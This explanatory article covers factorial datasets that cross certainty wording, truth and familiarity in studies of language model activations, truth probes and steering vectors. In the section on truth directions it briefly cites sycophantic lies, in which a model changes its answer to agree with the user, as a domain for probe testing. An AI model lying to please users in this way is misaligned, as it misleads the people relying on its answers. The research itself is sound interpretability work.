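# Factorial datasets that cross expressed certainty, truth and familiarity in language models

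## Expressed certainty, truth and familiarity in language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Much of that text, and much of what the model writes in answer to questions, consists of factual claims. Each claim is worded firmly or tentatively, is true or false, and concerns something the model either learned in training or had no chance to learn. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents certainty have to separate these three properties, which is difficult because they are correlated in ordinary text. Crossed datasets separate them by combining each kind of wording with true and false claims, and with known and unknown ones.

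If a model's training text ends in December 2023, that text gives the location of Paris many thousands of times but contains no report of the 2024 Olympics.

| Wording | Truth | Familiar claim | Unfamiliar claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | True | It is certain that Paris is in France. | It is certain that Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. |
| Confident | False | It is certain that Paris is in Japan. | It is certain that Kishane Thompson won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. |
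| Hedged | True | It may be that Paris is in France. | It may be that Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. |
| Hedged | False | It may be that Paris is in Japan. | It may be that Kishane Thompson won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. |

*Expressed certainty* is how sure the wording of a claim sounds. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) define the opposite, verbal uncertainty, as one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing it. "Perhaps Canberra" therefore has higher verbal uncertainty than "Canberra".

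*Truth value* is a property of the claim inside the sentence, regardless of the wording around it. The hedged sentence about Japan therefore counts as false, even though its speaker commits to very little.

*Familiarity* is whether the model has learned the relevant fact or entity. It depends on both the claim and the model, since a model trained on text from 2025 would probably have learned the Olympic result. The false sentence about Japan counts as familiar because the model learned where Paris is. In the preprint *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) measured familiarity by giving the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B the openings of 200 factual sentences and letting it continue with its most probable words. A fact counted as known if the right answer appeared within eight tokens (words or pieces of words). The model passed on 64 of the 200. This is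 a lower bound, because a model may have learned a fact and still continue the sentence some other way.

*Internal confidence*, the model's degree of certainty, has no column in the table because a dataset's writers can't put it into a sentence. Researchers estimate it from the model's probabilities, its repeated answers or its internal activity. It differs from *verbalized confidence*, the number or phrase a model uses to rate its answer. For example, a model can write "certainly" before an answer that changes each time someone repeats the question.

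### Estimating internal confidence from repeated answers

A model usually draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so its answers to one question vary. Some of that variation is only phrasing. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" differ as strings and agree as answers, and a measure of confidence should treat them alike. Semantic entropy does this in three steps, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out: sample several answers, group those that imply one another in both directions, and compute the entropy over the groups. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) gives, each group k has a probability pₖ equal to its share of the samples, and the entropy is

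H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the three terms are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is about 0.80. With ten samples, H can range from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use a related measure that scores a single sentence. They take one answer and sample further answers. The confidence is one minus the fraction of those samples that contradict the original answer. If the further answers were the ten samples above, three would contradict Canberra, giving it a confidence of 0.7. Sydney would have a confidence of 0.2.

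Both measures track consistency rather than correctness. A model that gives the same wrong city ten times has an entropy of zero, and so does a model that replies "I don't know" ten times. Ji and colleagues treat the low entropy of such refusals as an artefact of the method.

### Why the properties travel together

People hedge more when they are wrong. In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) showed 22 students a short film of a staged stabbing, interviewed them, and counted the hedges in each statement, which are expressions such as "I think" or "maybe" that weaken an assertion. Each additional hedge was associated with roughly half the odds of the statement being correct. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with 56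 people, interviewed them twice, two weeks apart, and collected 6,238 correct and 2,050 incorrect statements. Hedges predicted accuracy in both interviews. Smith and Clark, cited in the 2022 study, had earlier found more hedges in wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Spoken interviews are only indirect evidence about the text models train on, but if writers hedge even somewhat similarly, a model could predict their text better by associating tentative wording with error.

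The same association appears in what models write. Ji and colleagues put trivia questions to three models of seven or eight billion parameters and had a larger model rate the verbal uncertainty of each answer from 0 to 1. On the standard question set TriviaQA, Llama 3.1's wrong answers averaged 0.50 and its right answers 0.16. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure entities, the averages were 0.61 and 0.17. Familiarity seems to vary with both certainty and correctness. Llama 3.1 answered 71.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and declined 5.4%, while on PopQA it answered 23.5% correctly and declined 42.8%. The two sets differ in more than obscurity, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the expectation that a model makes more errors and expresses more doubt where it knows less.

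Hedges are not necessarily a good measure of internal confidence. For Llama 3.1, the correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (a set of search-engine questions) and 0.05 on PopQA. Refusals probably explain part of the low correlation on PopQA, because consistent refusals express high doubt but have low entropy.

Liu and Cohan examined the link phrase by phrase in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences that contained it. The averages were close together and varied between datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when they excluded sentences without a hedge, so much of the stability in the ranking came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence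 Estimation* (2025) had already reported unstable rankings, but it defined a phrase's confidence as the share of answers containing it that were correct. It therefore compared expressed certainty with truth, while Liu and Cohan compared expressed certainty with internal confidence.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model's behaviour does not show how the network represents certainty, truth or familiarity. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*, and the numbers inside the network while it processes a text are called *activations*. Studies of factual statements usually record the residual stream at the last token, where the network has had access to the whole sentence. That token is often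 the full stop. Using the full stop helps because the last token would otherwise be the answer word, and Vicidomini found that true and false sentences were then slightly separable even before the first layer.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier for activations. In the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, it computes

p = σ(w · (h − μ)),

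where h is the activation vector, μ is the average activation in the training data, w is a vector of weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until p matches the labels as well as it can. A truth probe has true and false as its labels, and w is then a candidate *truth direction*.

*Difference in means* finds a direction without any fitting, by averaging the activations of each group and subtracting one average from the other: θ = μ₊ − μ₋. Marks and Tegmark (2023) favor this method in *The Geometry of Truth*, arguing that logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, can tilt its direction away from the feature of interest to avoid interference from an overlapping feature. But if the confident sentences in a dataset are true more often than the hedged ones, the difference between their averages will also include any representation of truth in the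 model's activations.

Researchers compare two directions using *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. A low value is weaker evidence of separateness than it seems. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), the activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100, so the remaining dimensions could add noise to the comparison. Plain cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one domain worked in another. A version that gives more weight to the dimensions along which the data vary accounted for 98%.

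The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a truth probe, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A value near 0 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly in the wrong order.

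A high AUROC establishes that a linear rule can read a property from the activations. It leaves open whether the network uses the property. *Steering* tests this by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αr.

Here r is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the shift along it. Ji and colleagues calculated r as the difference in means between questions that a model answered tentatively and questions it answered firmly. Positive values of α made the answers more tentative, and negative values made them firmer.

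### The truth direction and its limits

Most of these tools came to this topic from research on truth. Several groups had trained truth probes by 2023, but Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they had detected something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark responded by using very simple statements. For their "cities" dataset, they filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 people, pairing each city once with its true country and once with a false one. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that an ending such as "China" did not indicate whether a sentence was true. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups, and probes trained on one topic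 also worked on others. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy.

True sentences are often more probable as text, so a "truth" probe might instead detect probable text. In the cities data, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence was 0.85. Negating the sentences reversed the correlation to −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France, which makes the sentence false.

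Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset, "likely", from text that makes no particular factual claims. LLaMA-13B generated passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. Probes trained on this contrast did well on datasets where truth and probability coincided, but worse than chance on some where they conflicted. The truth probes therefore cannot be detecting only how probable the text is.

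The intervention results are harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each direction and scored the effect so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant that the model treated false statements as it normally treated true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from cities and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from "likely" scored 0.70, although it was a poor classifier of truth. They suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the vocabulary statements they tested on. Evidently, a direction can change how a model treats true and false statements without being a truth direction. Steering with a certainty direction may have the same problem, so an effect on the model's output would not be enough to show that the direction represents certainty.

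Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed. The statements also cannot separate truth from certainty. Every sentence in the cities data is a flat assertion about something the models had very probably learned, so the true sentences are nearly the same as the ones the models would confidently assert.

Later work questioned whether every model has a truth direction of this kind. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a generous criterion because a probe barely better than chance passes it. Probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude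 that more capable models have more consistent truth directions. To check that the probes were not creating the structure themselves, they also tested a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Part of the inconsistency may also come from the choice of layer, since they read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues tested every layer of the instruction-tuned version of that model and found that probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, while probes from the middle layers ranked them correctly. Layer 12 falls in the transition between the two. This finding does not establish whether the choice of layer matters for Llama-2-7B, which Poulis and colleagues did not test and in which Bao and colleagues found little separation at any layer for most topics.

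Added wording can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. A phrase such as "it is certain that" also adds words, so a truth probe trained on bare statements may behave differently on hedged and confident ones for reasons that have little to do with certainty. A probe's failure to transfer also doesn't prove that two representations are separate. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, yet a single probe trained on all their domains together worked well on each.

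Familiarity may also affect how well a truth direction works. Vicidomini used a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, and 0.792 on a larger set from which it had reproduced about a third. The sets also differ in subject matter, and this is one small model, but the drop is consistent with a truth direction working best on facts the model has learned.

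A researcher who subtracts the average representation of hedged answers from that of confident answers therefore can't be sure what the resulting vector encodes. It may encode the wording, the errors that are more common among hedged answers, or the model's lack of knowledge about the questions that prompted those answers. Researchers can use crossed datasets to test whether a certainty direction exists that is distinct from truth and from what the model knows.

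## What a crossed design can and cannot separate

A dataset that crosses wording, truth and familiarity, each with two levels, has eight cells. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the table codes each property as +1 or −1. The sign c is +1 for confident wording and −1 for hedged, t is +1 for true claims and −1 for false, and f is +1 for familiar claims and −1 for unfamiliar. The last four columns are products of these signs.

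| Sentence | c | t | f | ct | cf | tf | ctf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is certain that Paris is in France. | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| It is certain that Paris is in Japan. | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| It is certain that Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres in 2024. | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| It is certain that Kishane Thompson won the men's 100 metres in 2024. | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
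| It may be that Paris is in France. | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| It may be that Paris is in Japan. | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| It may be that Noah Lyles won the men's 100 metres in 2024. | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| It may be that Kishane Thompson won the men's 100 metres in 2024. | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

Each column has four plus signs and four minus signs, and so does the row-by-row product of any two columns. If every cell has the same number of statements, a researcher can therefore estimate the effect of one column while the effects of the others average out.

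### Contrasts and interactions

The activation for a statement can then be written as a sum of vectors:

h = μ + cC + tT + fF + ctJ + cfK + tfL + ctfM + ε.

Here μ is the average over all eight cells, and C, T and F are the main effects of certainty, truth and familiarity. J is the interaction of certainty with truth, K of certainty with familiarity and L of truth with familiarity. M is the three-way interaction, and ε is everything else that varies between statements, such as topic and length.

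Each vector is one-eighth of the sum of the cells' average activations, with each average multiplied by its sign in the relevant column. C is half the difference between the average of the four confident cells and the average of the four hedged cells, so the plain difference in means equals 2C. J is a quarter of the amount by which the true–false difference under confident wording exceeds the true–false difference under hedged wording.

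Eight vectors can fit any eight cell averages exactly, so the equation holds for any network. It restricts the averages only if some of its terms are zero. If J, K, L and M are all zero, the effects of the three properties add together.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applies the two-factor version of this equation to a model's own answers, crossing whether an answer is correct with whether the model afterwards judges it correct. Lu shows that the interaction cancels out of both main effects. A common shortcut, comparing only the two cells where the properties agree, gives the sum of both main effects. In the grid above, subtracting the average for hedged, false, unfamiliar claims from the average for confident, true, familiar ones gives 2(C + T + F + M), which mixes certainty with the other three terms.

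### An unbalanced dataset, worked through

Suppose C, T and F are perpendicular, each has length 1, and there are no interactions. A researcher collects equal numbers of confident and hedged statements. Of the confident statements, 80% are true and familiar and 20% are false and unfamiliar. For the hedged statements, these percentages are reversed.

Among the confident statements, t averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and among the hedged ones it averages −0.6. The same goes for f. The difference in means is therefore

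2C + 1.2T + 1.2F.

The estimated certainty direction has length √(4 + 1.44 + 1.44), or about 2.62. Its cosine with the true certainty direction is only 2/2.62, or about 0.76, and its cosine with the truth direction is 1.2/2.62, or about 0.46. If the researcher also estimates a truth direction from these statements, they get 1.2C + 2T + 2F. The cosine between the two estimates is 0.89, even though certainty and truth are exactly perpendicular in the network.

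The usual check, testing a probe on new statements with the same 80:20 imbalance, would miss the problem. Projecting a statement onto the mixed direction gives a score of 2c + 1.2t + 1.2f. Ignoring noise, these scores would separate confident from hedged wording in the new statements with an AUROC of 0.96. But the hedged, true and familiar statement "It may be that Paris is in France" scores 0.4, while the confident, false and unfamiliar statement "It is certain that Kishane Thompson won the men's 100 metres in 2024" scores −0.4, so the AUROC between those two cells is 0.

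With equal numbers in all eight cells, the difference in means is 2C. Unequal numbers are tolerable if the researcher gives every cell average the same weight, although the estimate loses some precision. A hundred confident statements split 80:20 between two cells then estimate the confident average about as well as 64 split evenly. Empty cells are a more serious problem. The dataset in this example has no true unfamiliar claims and no false familiar ones. Reweighting can still recover C, but it can't separate T from F.

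### When the effect of truth depends on wording

Balanced cells recover the average effect of each property, which can be misleading. If the three directions stay perpendicular but truth has a coefficient of 1.0 under confident wording and 0.4 under hedged wording, the main effect of truth is 0.7, and the interaction adds or subtracts 0.3 along the same direction. The cosine between the certainty and truth directions is still 0, but the gap between true and false statements falls from 2.0 under confident wording to 0.8 under hedged wording, so a truth probe loses 60% of its margin on hedged text. If other variation along the direction has a standard deviation of 1, AUROC falls from about 0.92 to 0.71. With coefficients of 1 and −1, the main effect of truth would be zero, even though a probe trained on either wording alone would work well on that wording.

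An interaction can also have a direction of its own. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, crossed truth with polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or contains a negation. They approximated each activation as

μᵢ + τG + τpP,

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Each dataset i covers one topic in one polarity and has its own average μᵢ, which absorbs any main effect of polarity. Along G, the general truth direction, true statements scored higher than false ones for both polarities, with an AUROC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B. Along P, AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral models.

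This explains why probes trained without negations fail on sentences containing "not". The difference in means for affirmative statements points along G + P, but true and false negated statements differ along G − P. The dot product of these directions is |G|² − |P|², so the probe transfers if G is longer, falls to chance if the lengths are equal, and ranks false negated statements above true ones if P is longer. Certainty phrases could have the same effect. A truth direction fitted only to sentences that begin "It is certain that" is T + J, but true and false hedged sentences differ along T − J.

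Hedging could also leave the true–false gap intact and lower every score by the same amount. This would happen if the certainty direction overlapped the direction a truth probe uses. AUROC among hedged sentences would stay the same, but a cutoff chosen on confident sentences would misclassify many of them. Varshney (2026) simulated both kinds of damage in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* to study probes on compressed copies of a model. A uniform shift left AUROC unchanged while accuracy at a fixed cutoff fell from 0.735 to 0.550, and refitting the cutoff recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, AUROC changed by up to 0.13 and a new cutoff recovered only 17–37% of the loss. An experiment with hedged text therefore needs to measure both AUROC within each wording and accuracy at a single cutoff across wordings.

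### What a full grid leaves tied together

A model can't have learned whether an unfamiliar claim is true, so its activations should distinguish Lyles from Thompson only through cues such as plausibility. If it gives a probability near 1 to familiar true claims, near 0 to familiar false claims and 0.5 to every unfamiliar claim, applying the signs in the table gives a truth effect and a truth–familiarity interaction of 0.25 each. A direction for what the model believes would therefore contribute equally to T and L. Belief and truth coincide among familiar claims, and the grid can't separate them unless it includes claims that the model has learned wrongly.

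Internal confidence is also confounded with familiarity in this example. If we measure confidence as the distance from 0.5 of the probability the model assigns to a claim, it is 0.5 for every familiar claim and 0 for every unfamiliar one, which matches the pattern of the f column. The vector F could therefore represent whether the model has learned a fact, how confident it is, or both. To separate them, a researcher has to measure internal confidence for each claim and include familiar claims to which the model assigns a probability near 0.5.

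### Balance, orthogonality, correlation and causation

Researchers describe certainty and truth as "separate" or "independent" in several senses, and evidence for one sense is often not evidence for another. In a dataset with *balanced labels*, confident sentences are true as often as hedged ones. *Orthogonal directions* are a property of the model, and mean that its certainty vector C and truth vector T are perpendicular. Balancing the labels lets a researcher estimate C without contamination from T, but it can't make the two vectors perpendicular.

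Whether the *projections are uncorrelated* depends on both the labels and the angle between the directions. In the 80:20 dataset, the directions are perpendicular, but a statement's positions along C and T correlate at 0.6 because the labels are correlated at 0.6. If the labels are balanced but C and T have a cosine of 0.4, the correlation is 0.69, since each projection picks up some of the other property. Marks and Tegmark correct for this kind of overlap by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which tilts the probe away from features that vary for other reasons.

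The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer between truth probes measures the same thing. For two probe vectors a and b, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb)).

In simulations with five kinds of data, the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for at least 95% of the variance in transfer, while plain cosine accounted for as little as 1%.

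Lu's results illustrate that balancing labels does not guarantee uncorrelated projections. The correctness direction came from a contrast that gives the four cells equal weight. In seven of eight tests on held-out questions, however, it scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. Under Lu's equation, the ranking reverses in this way whenever b cos θ is greater than a, where a is the length of the correctness effect, b is the length of the self-judgement effect and θ is the angle between them. A strong neighbouring feature can thus dominate the projection even when the direction is estimated correctly. The experiments don't establish that this is why the ranking reversed.

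*Causal independence* means that moving the activations along C changes how certain the output sounds without changing how the model treats truth. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out a simple geometric account in which features can vary independently only if they are perpendicular. This holds at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, but later layers transform the activations non-linearly, so two perpendicular changes can still affect the same behaviour.

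Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering toward one behaviour changes another. They steered three open models toward dozens of behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in these effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%. No similarity measure could do very well, because it gives one value per pair, while the effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with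 opposite signs.

The steering vectors in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) had pairwise cosines of at most 0.086, but steering with one still affected behaviours that others targeted. Steering along a direction that a probe can read may also have little effect. Ying and colleagues found that steering along domain-specific truth directions raised a model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, whereas steering along the general truth direction slightly worsened performance.

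### Interpreting a small cosine

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report cosines below 0.04 between probe weights for stated confidence and for accuracy, and call the two directions orthogonal. Whether these cosines are small depends on what they would have been if the directions were unrelated and if they were identical.

Cosines between random vectors are the usual lower reference. The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/d and a typical component is about 1/√d in size. If one axis lies along a second vector, the cosine between the two vectors is the component on that axis, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains. For d = 3,584, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 0.017. *Relevance Supervision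 Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats three standard deviations as the threshold for a meaningful cosine, which would be about 0.05 here. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares the cosines between its probe weights with a random range of ±0.036 for Llama-3.1-70B.

These thresholds are probably too low, because they assume that every direction is equally likely, and real activations vary mostly along a few. If the errors in two estimated directions follow the same pattern, the threshold should be based on the effective dimensionality. Ying and colleagues put this below 100 for their data, so unrelated directions could easily have a cosine of 0.1. Raw activation vectors also tend to share a component that makes them look alike, which *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*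 (2026) analyses for text embeddings. Subtracting one group's average from another's removes any component that is constant across the dataset.

Other shared components remain after the subtraction. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares emotion directions in a speech model and attributes roughly a third of their apparent similarity to having the same speakers in the recordings. In a crossed dataset, a shared cell can also make directions look more similar. For example, a researcher might compute a certainty direction by subtracting the average for hedged true statements from the average for confident true ones, and a truth direction by subtracting the average for confident false statements from that same confident true average. Both directions then include the sampling error in the confident true average, so their cosine would be about 0.5 even if neither property affected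 the activations. Contrasts that use all the cells equally avoid this, as long as the cells are about equally noisy.

The cosine between two directions also depends on how they are found. If C and T have a cosine of 0.4 and the data contain no noise, the vectors that read out each property without picking up the other have a cosine of −0.4, because each must be perpendicular to the other property's direction. Noise and regularisation, which penalises large weights, will shift the cosine between fitted probes from this value, possibly to around zero. Two probes can therefore have nearly perpendicular weights even though the features they read overlap.

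The opposite error is to mistake noise for orthogonality. Two imperfect estimates of the same direction have a cosine below 1, and imperfect estimates of two related directions look less related than they are. The standard check is *split-half agreement*, which means dividing the data in two, computing the direction from each half and taking the cosine between the results. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* for directions that separate pleased from annoyed messages, and kept all the messages on a topic in the same half so that shared topics couldn't inflate the agreement. A crossed dataset likewise needs to keep the confident and hedged versions of a sentence in the same half, since they make the same claim.

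Varshney derives how high the agreement should be for a difference in means:

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of examples in each group, and ρ is the distance between the group averages, in units of the standard deviation along one dimension. For harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 of each, the expected agreement was 0.978–0.994 depending on the layer, and the groups differed by 0.84 to 1.56 standard deviations per dimension. Certainty phrases might produce a much smaller difference. With 200 statements per group, agreement would fall to 0.25 if the groups differed by about 0.08 standard deviations per dimension.

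The observed cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two estimates. If each direction has a split-half agreement of 0.25, a true cosine of 0.4 appears as 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 when each estimate comes from half the data. For estimates from all the data, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives a higher reliability of 0.4, so the observed cosine becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Someone who compared either observed cosine only with 1 would probably report that the directions were nearly orthogonal. Said and colleagues caution that activations may not satisfy the assumptions behind these formulas, so the formulas are better for judging how much a cosine could have shrunk than for recovering its exact value.

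A probe can classify well at a layer where the estimated direction is unreliable. With Yoruba text in the smallest Gemma 4 model, Said and colleagues found a split-half agreement of only 0.101, although a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly. A direction with high agreement may still track the wrong property. At one layer of another model, AfroLlama, agreement reached 0.943, but the supposed sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. Certainty phrases also differ in length, so a certainty direction could be equally reproducible because it tracks length.

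Split-half agreement also gives an upper reference point for the cosine between two directions. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between directions for two kinds of error with the agreement of each direction with itself. In the speech model, the direction for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across different speakers and 0.60 with surprise. The cosine with surprise was almost as high as the data allowed, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the two emotions are distinct. Reliability can also show that a low value is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) calculates that noise would reduce a correlation of 0.30 between models to no less than 0.22, so noise could not explain the near-zero correlations it reports.

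Even a reliable cosine applies only to the layer where it was measured. *ORBIT* (2026) describes pairs of steering vectors for tone that are almost perpendicular at some layers and strongly opposed at others.

### Tests that go beyond the cosine

A more direct test is to fit a direction in some cells and try it in others. A certainty direction fitted to true, familiar claims is C + J + K + M, up to a factor of two. Confident and hedged versions of false, unfamiliar claims differ by C − J − K + M, up to the same factor. The direction transfers only if C + M is longer than J + K, so the test would reveal large interactions that a cosine between main effects could miss.

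The most informative cells are those where two explanations predict opposite results. For certainty and truth, these are hedged true claims and confident false ones. A probe that tracks certainty should score the confident false claims higher, and one that actually tracks truth should do the opposite. Lu also made this kind of comparison across subjects, fitting directions to answers about mathematics and testing them on the conflicting answers to questions about films, then doing the reverse. The self-judgement direction kept its expected ranking in all eight tests, and the correctness direction did so in none.

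Another test removes one property and measures what remains of the other. A researcher projects out a direction u of length 1 by replacing each activation h with h − (h · u)u, then fits a new certainty probe. The direction u has to come from balanced data. In the 80:20 example, projecting the contaminated truth direction out of the contaminated certainty direction raises the certainty direction's cosine with C from 0.76 to 0.92. But its cosine with T changes from 0.46 to −0.28, so it now gives false statements higher scores than true ones.

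Removing a single direction may also leave a lot of truth information behind. Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly training a truth probe, projecting out its direction and training another on the remainder. This procedure makes the directions perpendicular to one another, and each of the first five classified statements well across domains. If a certainty probe still works after one truth direction is removed, it may be relying on another.

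*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) removes directions from steering vectors. Some of these vectors change the risks a model takes, and others change how it describes its attitude to risk. Removing the self-report directions from two of the behavioural vectors left 97% and 92% of their effects. Removing twelve "shortcut" directions from the vector based on task instructions left only 32% of its effect, because that vector had depended largely on cues about quantities. So a steering vector can be independent of the property a researcher was worried about and still work mostly through another property.

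The causal test is to steer each property in turn and measure all three. Ong and colleagues steered each direction at five strengths within the range where the text remained coherent, and took the slope of each behaviour's score as the effect. Steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20–0.25 for the median significant side effect. A version for certainty would measure how firm the wording is, whether the model accepts true and false claims, and whether it can still recall the relevant facts. It would also need to steer along truth and familiarity, because these could still affect certainty even if steering certainty didn't affect them.

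### The search for a complete dataset

A search of arXiv, a preprint server, found no dataset that fills all eight cells. It returned three papers on related questions. One, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), studies expressions of uncertainty using short statements of one fact each. Another, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), examines whether the doubt in a model's wording matches its internal confidence.

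*Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) examines how expressions of certainty in a prompt affect the answer. In an exploratory look at The Pile, a large collection of training text, it found that phrases such as "I'm sure" often occurred in questions, while people attempting an answer used expressions of uncertainty. A certainty direction might therefore partly encode the difference between asking and answering, which no column in the grid controls for. This was one search of one collection, and a complete dataset may exist elsewhere.

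Studies that cross only two of the properties leave some effects mixed together. An experiment that varies wording and truth but uses only familiar claims estimates the sums C + K and T + L, so it can't show whether the certainty direction would be the same for unfamiliar claims. A second experiment that varies wording and familiarity but uses only true claims would bring the total to six of the eight cells. Confident and hedged versions of false, unfamiliar claims would still be missing, and without them a researcher can't measure how a model responds to truth when it has no knowledge of the claim.

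## Writing the statements: certainty phrases, truth labels and controls

Choosing certainty phrases for the eight cells is harder than it looks. Almost any claim, whether true or false, familiar or unfamiliar, can follow "It is certain that" or "It may be that". But English has many ways to express certainty, and each also changes something else about the sentence.

| Type of phrase | Confident | Hedged | What else changes |
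|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Paris must be in France. | Paris might be in France. | "Must" suggests that the speaker inferred the claim. |
| Adverb | Paris is certainly in France. | Paris is possibly in France. | The phrase interrupts the claim. |
| Impersonal clause | It is certain that Paris is in France. | It is possible that Paris is in France. | The claim starts four words later. |
| First-person verb | I know that Paris is in France. | I suspect that Paris is in France. | A speaker appears, and "know" implies that the claim is true. |
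| Attributed belief | Maria is sure that Paris is in France. | Maria suspects that Paris is in France. | The certainty is Maria's, not the writer's. |
| Percentage | I am 95% certain that Paris is in France. | I am 30% certain that Paris is in France. | A number appears, and a low one suggests that the claim is probably false. |

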